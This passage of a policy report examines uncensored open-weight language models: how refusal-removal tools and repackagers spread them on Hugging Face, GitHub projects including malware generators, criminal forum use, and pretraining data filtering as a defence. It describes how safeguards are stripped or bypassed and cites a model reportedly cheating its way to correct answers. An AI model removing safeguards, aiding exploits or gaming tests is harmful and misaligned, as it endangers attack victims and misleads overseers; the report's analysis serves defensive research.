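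Sokhansanj found a similar pattern in downloads. Five accounts had 60.6% of the 43.1 million downloads he could trace, and 20 had 85.8%. (In his abstract, he attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts.) The same repackager had the largest share of downloads, at 21.5%. The total of 43.1 million is modest for the hub, where a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

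Users influence which models get repackaged. The largest account runs a public request page with about 3,000 discussions. In one thread, *Info*, the user sin2piusc asked why anyone would request anything from the account. The reply was that people do so when they have a language model and want a compressed version, and "that's pretty much it". The process doesn't require money or a partnership with the producer. A producer uploads a model, someone who wants to run it at home asks for a smaller file, and the repackager's partly automated system makes one.

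Requests would help explain why copies are so unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals had roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged just under two. 10a Labs does not report how many originals had no copies. If many had none, deleting them would remove those models from the hub entirely.

The request system also raises doubts about how far the big repackagers specialise in uncensored models. 10a Labs reports that 80% of the largest account's output is uncensored, but someone in the *Info* thread counted 5,401 models on the account, which would make the 2,905 uncensored ones 54% of the total. For the third account, the census gives 6%, although 364 uncensored models out of more than 26,000 is 1.4%. At least one of the three accounts, and probably a second, is better described as a general conversion service that also handles uncensored models.

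### Do people use the copies?

10a Labs argues that compression makes published models usable in practice. Sokhansanj's figures seem to contradict this. Compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories he studied but only 10.1% of downloads, and he concluded that most people preferred full-size versions.

The 10.1% figure is probably too low. It amounts to about 4.4 million downloads, but the largest repackager, whose main business is compressing models, had more than 9.2 million alone. Sokhansanj excluded a third of the repositories from his format analysis because their labels were unclear, which may explain the mismatch.

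Evidence from machines in use favours 10a Labs. Ollama is a free program for running language models at home, and users can install models from its own catalogue with one command. Some owners accidentally leave it open to the internet. SentinelLABS scanned 175,108 such machines over 293 days for *Silent Brothers* and found that 72% of the model formats observed were heavily compressed, compared with 19% at the usual full size. Hugging Face doesn't count downloads from Ollama's catalogue, so its figures would miss many of these compressed models. The scan included ordinary models and covered only machines running Ollama, which suits compressed files. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that nine in ten users of uncensored models run the full-size version.

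### The one-command tool

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some programming skill. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and this rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

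The tool accounts for much of the increase, but perhaps not all. Models known to come from it made up about 55% of new originals, or roughly 185 a month. That leaves about 150 a month from other sources, well above the old monthly total of 89. If these figures are taken at face value, the tool accounts for three quarters of the growth.

That estimate could be too low or too high. The census could not identify the tool used for 38% of all the originals, so this tool may also have been used for some of the remaining 150. But some of its users would have found another way to do the same thing without it. The figure of 89 is also an average over nearly two years, and output may have been higher by the autumn of 2025. Sokhansanj's data make a steep existing trend less likely, because growth in his count had slowed by that August. Because the change was so sudden, occurring in a single month, the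 tool was very probably the main cause.

The tool also brought in new people, as the number of producers rose from about 640 to 1,055. Fewer than half of those who used it stopped after one model, compared with around 70% of those who used older training methods. Hugging Face drifted toward uncensored models, though from a very low level. Original uncensored models rose from about 0.1% to about 0.4% of the platform's net additions, which averaged some 75,000 to 85,000 models a month.

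How quickly people can uncensor new model families may matter more than the fourfold rise in the number of new models, which does not mean a fourfold rise in danger. One account used the tool to uncensor models from 72 families in 79 days. When a developer releases a more capable model, people who want a version without refusals can now expect to wait days instead of months, or make it themselves.

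### Applications and ease of installation

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on uncensored models and found 1,643 projects, a quarter of which it classed as openly malicious. People started about 30 such projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, several months before the one-command tool existed, so the tool cannot have started it.

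10a Labs attributes the growth to easier installation, mainly through Ollama. In their documentation, 43% of the projects mention Ollama and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models, which Ollama's catalogue includes by default, is used in 499 projects (30%).

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about the tool. The census did not compare these projects with other AI software. If the number of new ordinary chatbots on GitHub also grew fivefold, the uncensored share stayed the same, and the cause might be something as general as AI coding assistants. Ollama was spreading fast among all kinds of users. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reported that the number of Ollama servers open to the internet had almost tripled in two months, to about 20,000.

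Only 109 projects use models from the producer with 192 originals, but those projects have 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars that GitHub users have given to the whole set. The models that are easiest to install appear in the most projects, though hardly anyone may use many of them, and the projects with the most stars often rely on other models. A fairer test of 10a Labs' explanation would take models that entered Ollama's catalogue at different times and check whether the number of new projects using each one jumped soon afterwards.

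### What people want from them

Role-play is the best-documented lawful use of open models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) processed by open models, compared with 15% to 20% for programming.

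Most of this role-play was not labelled as sexual. Across all models, open and closed, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If the same split held for open models alone, adult role-play would be about 8% of their traffic. OpenRouter's software labelled only about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People who write sexual material may be less willing to do that, so the real figure could be higher.

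These figures are weak evidence about uncensored models, because OpenRouter offers hardly any. Sokhansanj found one among 529 models there in October 2025. The figures do suggest that a lot of role-play happens without uncensored models. Closed models with their safeguards in place still handled 42% of it in late 2025, down from about 70% in May. Aubakirova and colleagues think users prefer open models for role-play partly because those models filter less, but open models are also cheaper, and the study did not separate the two reasons.

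In March 2025, UpGuard found 117 servers run from home that exposed their users' prompts, which gave it a rare direct look at private use. Most showed a standard test question or nothing. The three with by far the longest prompts were all running erotic role-play. Over 24 hours, UpGuard recorded 952 messages on two of them, covering 108 scenarios. Five scenarios involved children, some as young as seven. Three operators who left their servers exposed cannot represent everyone who runs a model at home. But the same servers were producing fiction about consenting adults and sexual stories about children, both of which a model that refuses nothing will write.

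Open requests for a model without limits seem rare on self-hosted machines. SentinelLABS found standard "uncensored" instructions on 201 of the 175,108 machines it scanned, or about 0.1%. The count is a minimum because the researchers could not see every machine's instructions, and someone whose model has already lost its refusals doesn't need to tell it not to refuse.

### Companies that pay for uncensored models

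Some people will pay for chatbots with fewer content restrictions. Krebs on Security (2024) quotes a *Fortune* profile of Chub AI, a role-play site with fees starting at $5 a month. Its founder said he had started it to help people get around other companies' content rules. *Fortune* found more than 500 scenarios on the site that involved sexual role-play with children.

Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 AI models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, went further. It commissioned the maker of a well-known family of uncensored models to adapt a 24-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral, and reports that the result refuses only 2.2% of requests. Venice also sells access to an uncensored role-play model at $0.50 per million input tokens, compared with $0.20 for its general uncensored model.

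A company paid for the commissioned model, but hobbyists then spread it free of charge through the same accounts that copy other developers' models. According to 10a Labs, repackagers made 73 copies of it, about 30 times the average for an original.

10a Labs also found 77 GitHub projects that use either this model or Venice's paid service. This number doesn't measure demand for the uncensored model, because a programmer who uses Venice's service may only want one of its mainstream models. The amounts Venice paid for the model and earns from its uncensored range are not public either. But Venice's decision to commission the model shows that at least one business expected enough customers to justify the expense.

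### The makers' case and the reply

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the one-command tool, told NPR that AI models, like search engines, are tools for finding and processing information, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent.

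Ordinary users have more practical complaints. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, and novelists may need a model that will write a murder or a sex scene. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and support security research. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, says police can use them to simulate attacks.

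Some of Sokhansanj's "unsafe" requests support the makers' case. They include a poem in praise of Tibetan independence and a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, which he used to test compliance with Chinese rules. A user in London who asks Qwen for that poem is not asking for anything dangerous, so part of the rise from 19.2% to 80.0% comes from answers that many people would want.

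Privacy is a weaker argument for removing refusals. A user who doesn't want a company to read their conversations can run an ordinary open model at home, and its refusals don't share their data with anyone. Similarly, a novelist needs a model that will write sex and violence, which is a much narrower change than making it explain how to build a bomb. The makers of uncensored models could answer that removing all refusals is simple, while removing only the needless ones takes careful work that few people have done. Sokhansanj suggests that developers could make uncensored models less appealing by letting communities or individuals adjust a model to their own values.

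*Guardrails Under Test* addresses the comparison with search engines. For each request, Tech Against Terrorism used software to search the web for what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then compared the results with the model's answer. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. This is evidence that models can be more useful to an attacker than a search engine. It is only indirect evidence that removing refusals makes models more dangerous, because most of the 27 still had their safeguards.

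Uncensored models can also encourage a user, which a search engine does not do. Hunter described models that responded enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and worried about the effect on someone with no other company. *Guardrails Under Test* makes a similar point about long conversations, in which a model can gradually settle a user's doubts and correct their mistakes. The article praises open models for their privacy and low cost, but argues that the same qualities would suit a terrorist, who could use one without an account, a log or a provider able to cut off access.

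Security research and fiction are good reasons for uncensored models to exist, but they don't require every such model to be available to anonymous visitors. Researchers could apply for access, as they do for some sensitive datasets. Weidmann would presumably object that someone else would still decide who deserves an unrestricted model, which is his main concern.

### Would deleting originals help?

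10a Labs concludes that taking down an original model achieves little because its copies survive. This is true if a hub deletes only the original, but all 8,164 copies in the census were also on Hugging Face, which could remove a model and its copies together. The links between them are often public, since 10a Labs traced about 1,800 copies to one producer. Hugging Face can't remove copies in Ollama's catalogue, on other sites or on people's own disks, and the census did not count those.

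10a Labs also calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, because action against a few large repackagers would affect more of what people can download than similar action against producers. The second-largest repackager's profile and 936 models disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection, though 10a Labs does not say whether the hub or the owner removed them. It says copies of the models remain elsewhere, but does not say how many. Searching for each model on Hugging Face and in Ollama's catalogue would be a simple way to find out how much removing one repackager limits what people can download.

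The leading repackager has changed before, which suggests that others would step in after a ban. In *theBloke's Impact*, maddes8cht (2023) described one account as the "unofficial go-to resource" for compressed models and wrote that nobody else offered a complete set. That account later became much less active, and by September 2025 another had taken the lead. But the hub had not banned the work, so a successor could build a following openly. After a ban, a new repackager would have to hide what the models were, which would make them harder for users to find.

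Closing the largest accounts would also remove thousands of ordinary compressed models that were not altered to remove refusals. Hugging Face could instead ask repackagers to turn down requests to compress uncensored models. That would deal with models labelled as uncensored in their names, and repackagers could keep compressing other models. But the company would have to decide that uncensored models are unacceptable in themselves, including those that people use for fiction or research.

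Even if hubs deleted all of these models, anyone with the one-command tool and a developer's original release could replace a deleted model the same day. NPR reports that the tool takes a few minutes to run, and that Weidmann is trying to keep it available if hubs start to remove the models. Far fewer people would use the tool than would install a ready-made copy, so deleting the models would mostly affect casual users and do little to stop a determined attacker.

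## Models marketed for cyberattacks

Before a language model that refuses nothing can serve as a hacking tool, someone has to give it instructions, connect it to other software and choose a target. Developers do much of this work in applications they publish on GitHub. On Hugging Face, some makers also advertise the models themselves for offensive hacking. The company removed one such model in October 2026 but left similar ones online.

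### What the applications do

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* includes 1,643 GitHub projects that, according to an AI classifier, use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. 10a Labs drew them from 44,705 candidate repositories, which it found by searching for model names, application keywords and topic tags.

| Kind of project | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored chatbots | about 610 | 37% |
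| Document-processing software | about 260 | 16% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 257 | 16% |
| Sexual role-play and storytelling | 92 | 6% |
| Malware generators | 9 | 0.5% |
| Coding tools and everything else | about 410 | 25% |

The classifier labelled 411 projects (25%) explicitly malicious. This label covers projects designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and those producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Cybersecurity tools and malware generators total only 266, so at least 145 of the malicious projects belong to other categories, and the 25% is not the share of projects built for breaking into computers.

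The other 1,232 projects (75%) are ambiguous because their functions could serve lawful or harmful purposes. A network's owner and an intruder can use the same program to look for weak points in the network. Software that summarises documents can handle a police force's case files or a batch of stolen emails. 10a Labs points out that the developers of these projects deliberately chose a model without safeguards. That is weak evidence of criminal intent, since an ordinary model might have refused to summarise even the police files.

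The two groups account for all 1,643 projects, so the classifier labelled none of them harmless, though some of the ambiguous projects probably are harmless. As with the models, no person checked the classifier's decisions.

One developer published a hacking chatbot, which had 201 stars on GitHub, and a malware generator, which had 25. Both ran on the same general-purpose uncensored model, which the developer had not trained further. The instructions, connected tools and interface made them hacking products. The evidence of this was on GitHub, so a moderator at Hugging Face who looked only at the model's page would probably have had no reason to connect the model with malware.

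Most of the projects seem to have small audiences. They average seven stars, though people can use software without giving it a star. Of the 1,643 projects, 110 mention the messaging service Telegram, where people can use a model through an ordinary chat without installing anything.

### Evidence of criminal use

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* looked for uncensored models in services and forums that criminals might use. Lin and colleagues first had to find the models. Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models by June 2024, and installing them one at a time, at no less than ten minutes each, would have taken more than 13 years.

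The team instead used the models' pages to trace which models and datasets each one came from. Software then classified the remaining models by these relations, using models and 171 datasets that the team had labelled as examples. For example, a model is probably uncensored if its parent has no safeguards and its training data consist of harmful answers, even if its page doesn't mention refusals.

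The team tested a random sample of 84 of the 11,598 models that this method identified as uncensored, and all 84 were uncensored. This suggests that the true error rate among the identified models is below about 3.5%, so up to about 400 of them could still be misclassified. The test can't measure how many uncensored models the method missed.

Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including models that never had any. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without moderation. Its downloads don't measure demand for models stripped of their safeguards.

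The team then looked for these models in use. They examined 188 web applications in seven directories of AI tools and found 52 that ran on uncensored models. They found another 229 applications on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums.

The forum listings come closest to showing criminal intent. Members mainly wanted uncensored models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two paid chatbots marketed to criminals. There were only 32 listings, but many people can follow one set of instructions. The study did not trace any listing to an attack or a victim.

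The paper's definition of cybercrime also includes sexual role-play and storytelling, which are lawful in many places when the characters are adults. Its example of a profitable service is an AI companion site that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If only a tenth paid, the site would have taken in about $28,000 a month, far more than all of Civitai's bounties. People's willingness to pay for uncensored companions does not show that they will pay for hacking tools.

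At least 25.5% of the open models behind the web applications were used in breach of their licences. A third of the uncensored models had spread from Hugging Face to five other hosting platforms, so if only Hugging Face removed a model, a copy would often remain elsewhere.

### One removal in October

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* that Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). The version's maker had stated in its name that they had removed the refusals for offensive hacking.

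In November the same maker still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals. Its name left out the offensive purpose, and visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it. The maker claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Other makers continued to openly advertise models for offensive hacking. One claimed on a model page that its GLM-5.3 derivative was built for that purpose and had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

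One possible explanation is that users reported only the first model. Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face acts on uncensored models only after users report them, and the company's removals of sexual models of real people followed a similar pattern. The model's name may also have mattered. If so, a maker could avoid removal by renaming a file, and Hugging Face would have changed how the model was advertised without making it less available. Comparing the weights of the removed version and the version still online would show whether they were the same model.

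Lin and colleagues treat uploading any uncensored model as a violation of Hugging Face's policy, but Stokel-Walker notes that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean its maker designed it for an attack. Stokel-Walker's reading fits the policy's wording better, because the ban depends on what a model is designed to do. It also fits Hugging Face's behaviour, since in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

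### Judging purpose by label

Even the word "offensive" can describe lawful work. In offensive security, companies hire testers to attack their systems with permission. The owner's permission distinguishes a tester from a criminal, but moderators cannot tell from a model file whether the owner has given it, just as they cannot tell from an adapter whether the woman it depicts consented.

Weidmann, who developed the one-command tool, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called Hugging Face's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but said that distributing the results to everyone was different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, described such models as "certainly problematic".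 Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, said he felt "a bit torn".

Some cyber defenders value open models. *when guardrails go wrong*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that a recent accidental attack on Hugging Face showed why such models make cyber defence easier. This is a good reason to let defenders have capable models, but a weaker reason to host one on a page that advertises ransomware capabilities.

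Woodward's distinction is useful here because deleting ready-made models would mostly affect casual users, few of whom are likely to have permission to attack anything. A professional tester can often remove a model's refusals or arrange access to a suitable model. Hugging Face could therefore act on pages that advertise malicious code without causing much trouble for testers. GitHub already considers advertising and documentation when it judges projects that could produce synthetic sexual images.

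A rule based on labels would miss a capable model with a bland name. It would also prioritise a model with an alarming name even if that model were of little use to an attacker.

### The base model's ability

Removing refusals makes a model more willing to help, but it doesn't teach the model to hack. About 41% of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs counted had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough for many home computers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its developer, Z.ai, released it under the permissive MIT licence. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Anyone who later removed its refusals started with a model that already had those skills.

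Anthropic, which makes the competing Claude models, tested GLM-5.3 in September. Its paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

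*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the counts behind that figure. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability.

An attacker can try more than once, so the chance of eventual success may be higher than 12%. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time. But a model would also score 12% on a test of 41 flaws if it always succeeded on five and always failed on the other 36, and further attempts would not help it.

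In a second test, of 100 tasks in open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, succeeded on none. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, but the test is too small to establish that on its own. If each task counted once and the two GLM models were equally capable, all four successes would come from GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time.

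Z.ai and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported much higher scores on ExploitBench, the benchmark behind the 12% figure. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's results in August, and Vonk gives CAISI's.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | Mythos Preview, 14% | Complete exploits, counting every attempt |
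| Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% | Not stated by Reuters |
| CAISI | 61.1% | Best American score, 100% | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |

The 12% and the 61.1% describe the same model, and much of the difference comes from the scoring. Each score is useful mainly for comparing models given the same test. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure of hacking ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated the June model's hacking ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, which was released four months before it. If open models keep advancing at this pace, uncensored versions will become more dangerous even if makers publish them no more often than they do now.

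Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open competitors are risky, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking at the time, and the security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested the official version on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

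The official version also refused none of the 13 tasks, perhaps because a simulated security exercise looks enough like authorised testing. GLM-5.3 does have safeguards, and Vonk reports that it refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before Anthropic altered it and between 2% and 12% afterwards. But Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Deleting every uncensored version from Hugging Face would therefore leave much of the model's hacking ability available.

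Cost is still an obstacle for some people. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the model's refusals and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Someone who downloads an altered version avoids that expense but still has to rent machines to run it.

Benchmarks may also overstate what the model can do with unfamiliar software. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. But memory does not explain all of the model's successes. In one of Anthropic's sessions, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and built a working exploit from them. The work took a day and required less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Anthropic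 reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The 12% result measures ability under test conditions, though Stokel-Walker cites it as evidence that the dangers "aren't hypothetical". There is much less evidence of real attacks with uncensored models.

In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Developers then disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

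A rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because defenders also use AI to find flaws and may be repairing software faster. Attackers also need more than a flaw. Lambert points to a Firefox exploit that the research group Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, and notes that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe is more worried. He argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercrime, but that privately run AI agents could help criminals with many tasks at once. He refers to two cases that Anthropic documented, one of them an espionage campaign that relied heavily on AI. If he is right, a test of exploit-building alone could underestimate the danger.

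In both cases the attackers used Claude, a closed model that runs on its provider's computers, so Anthropic could see the activity, block the accounts and publish a report. Nobody can monitor a model on an attacker's own machine in this way, so public records will tend to include more attacks with closed models even if criminals use open ones just as often. Investigators could reduce this bias by recording whether they find a locally run model among a suspect's files. They would still miss attackers who rented a server and erased it afterwards.

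## What base-model developers change before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or see how people use them. Before release, it controls what the model learns and what the licence allows. Stability AI tried to keep sexual images out of an image model in 2022, and the Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking material from a language model's training in October 2026. These cases and controlled experiments give some idea of which harmful fine-tunes a developer can make harder to build.

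### Stable Diffusion 2

Before releasing Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, Stability AI filtered the training pictures with a detector from LAION, the group that compiled them. The detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. According to the model card, which Microsoft reproduces, the company set the threshold at 0.1, which the card calls "conservative". A threshold that low would have removed harmless pictures along with pornography, such as a holiday photograph of a swimmer that scored 0.3.

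Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Pictures of buildings and landscapes improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

Users also complained that they could no longer easily generate images of celebrities or imitate particular artists. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* listed celebrity material among what Stability had removed. Fortune (2022) reported a different explanation from the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, who said that only the loss of sexual content came from cleaning the data and that the other changes came from how the tool encodes and receives data. Version 2 had a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator, so familiar prompts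 no longer worked as they had.

Mostaque also defended the filter, The Decoder reports, arguing that no critic had explained why a model should include both sexual content and images of children, since a model can combine things it has seen separately. He added that people who wanted sexual content could fine-tune the model to produce it. Some users expected people to do this. One, quoted by Creative Bloq, told others not to worry because they would soon be able to generate "your favorite celeb naked".

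Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. According to Microsoft's copy of the model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, version 2.1 was trained for 55,000 more steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at a threshold of 0.98. Stability AI said the filter still removed adult content, but at 0.98 it removes only images that the detector rates as almost certainly explicit, so an explicit image with a score of 0.9 would have stayed in. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers later got the model family that includes both versions to produce explicit images.

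The usual account is that users stayed with version 1.5, whose files were already public, because version 2 couldn't draw nudity. Wagner and Cetinic tested Civitai's ten most downloaded standalone models and found that most descended from version 1.5 or from a later model, Stable Diffusion XL, which is some evidence that users preferred other versions to version 2. But the sample is small and dates from about two years later, and larger counts, such as Hawkins and colleagues' count of Stable Diffusion models, don't separate the versions.

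The list also doesn't show why people preferred the earlier version. Version 2 was worse at depicting people in general and needed new prompts, which would have put off even someone who made fully clothed portraits. A monthly count of new fine-tunes for each version would be more informative. If the missing nudity was the main problem, people who made landscape models should have moved to version 2 while people who made sexual ones stayed with the earlier version.

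### Removing knowledge from a language model

Most language-model developers rely mainly on training the model to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such training as a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything. If the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, removing the refusals exposes much less dangerous ability, and an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

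In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder an attacker's job becomes when dangerous documents are removed from a model's training data. They trained several language models of identical design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological weapons from the data. They used a public set of questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

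The team compiled a list of technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training. In a looser version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

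The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that came without a list of options. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall. The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the removed topics. The models resisted this throughout the test, which ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

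The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, whereas models with one of the best later safeguards quickly regained it. This durability is useful on a hub, where ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

The attack was small in absolute terms, using less than 0.1% as much text as the original training and taking about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think obtaining good data would be harder, and note that the stand-in dataset and its questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

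The work of restoring filtered knowledge protects a hub less than it protects a single model, because only one person has to do it. If someone uploads a model with the knowledge restored, everyone else can download it for free, and repackagers can make it run on ordinary computers. Filtering therefore works best when few people can restore the knowledge and they are unlikely to share it.

The protection also failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered well. Adding another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic, largely stopped this, but no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. An attacker who can already find the right document gains less from the model, though the model could still help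 them understand what they found.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model needs no rare knowledge to produce an insult or agree to a harmful request, whereas a detailed fact about a virus comes from few documents. If they are right, filtering won't prevent most uncensored chatbots, whose users mainly want a model that will write whatever they ask.

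The models in these tests were much less capable than current ones, but there is some evidence on how size affects filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, again as a harmless stand-in, from models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Even their largest model, though, was tiny compared with one that has trillions of weights.

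Real releases are harder to interpret because there is often no unfiltered version for comparison. The makers of Evo 2, a model that works with DNA, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers improved some of the model's riskier abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how close the fine-tuned model came to one trained on those genomes from the start.

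### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed security-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of nearly three trillion weights, but kept general coding tasks. It then published a comparison with a similar version trained without the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which the model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to build an exploit that could run arbitrary code.

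| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The figures for K3 and DeepSeek come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3 that it would have had without the cuts.

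At least two things could explain why the effect was so small. One is that Moonshot started filtering late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, and Maier says the company removed data from the middle and final stages. The model therefore kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its earliest and largest stage of training.

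The other explanation is that hacking and programming overlap. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles memory or input, and test its ideas. Ordinary programming teaches all of these skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit an ability so closely tied to useful ones. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer could train a smaller coding model from scratch without security data. If it still became good at exploiting flaws, the overlap would be the main reason.

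The 9.5-point gap applies to the model as Moonshot released it. Anyone who fine-tunes it on security exercises may be able to close the gap, and public write-ups of old flaws are much easier to find than expert data on dangerous viruses. Moonshot could test this by fine-tuning the released model on public material and recording how much training it takes to match the unfiltered version's 90.5%.

Still, Moonshot's choice differs sharply from that of Z.ai, which had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro somewhat less useful for attacks even after people remove its refusals, which is an advantage over a safeguard that consists only of refusals.

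### A face the model never saw

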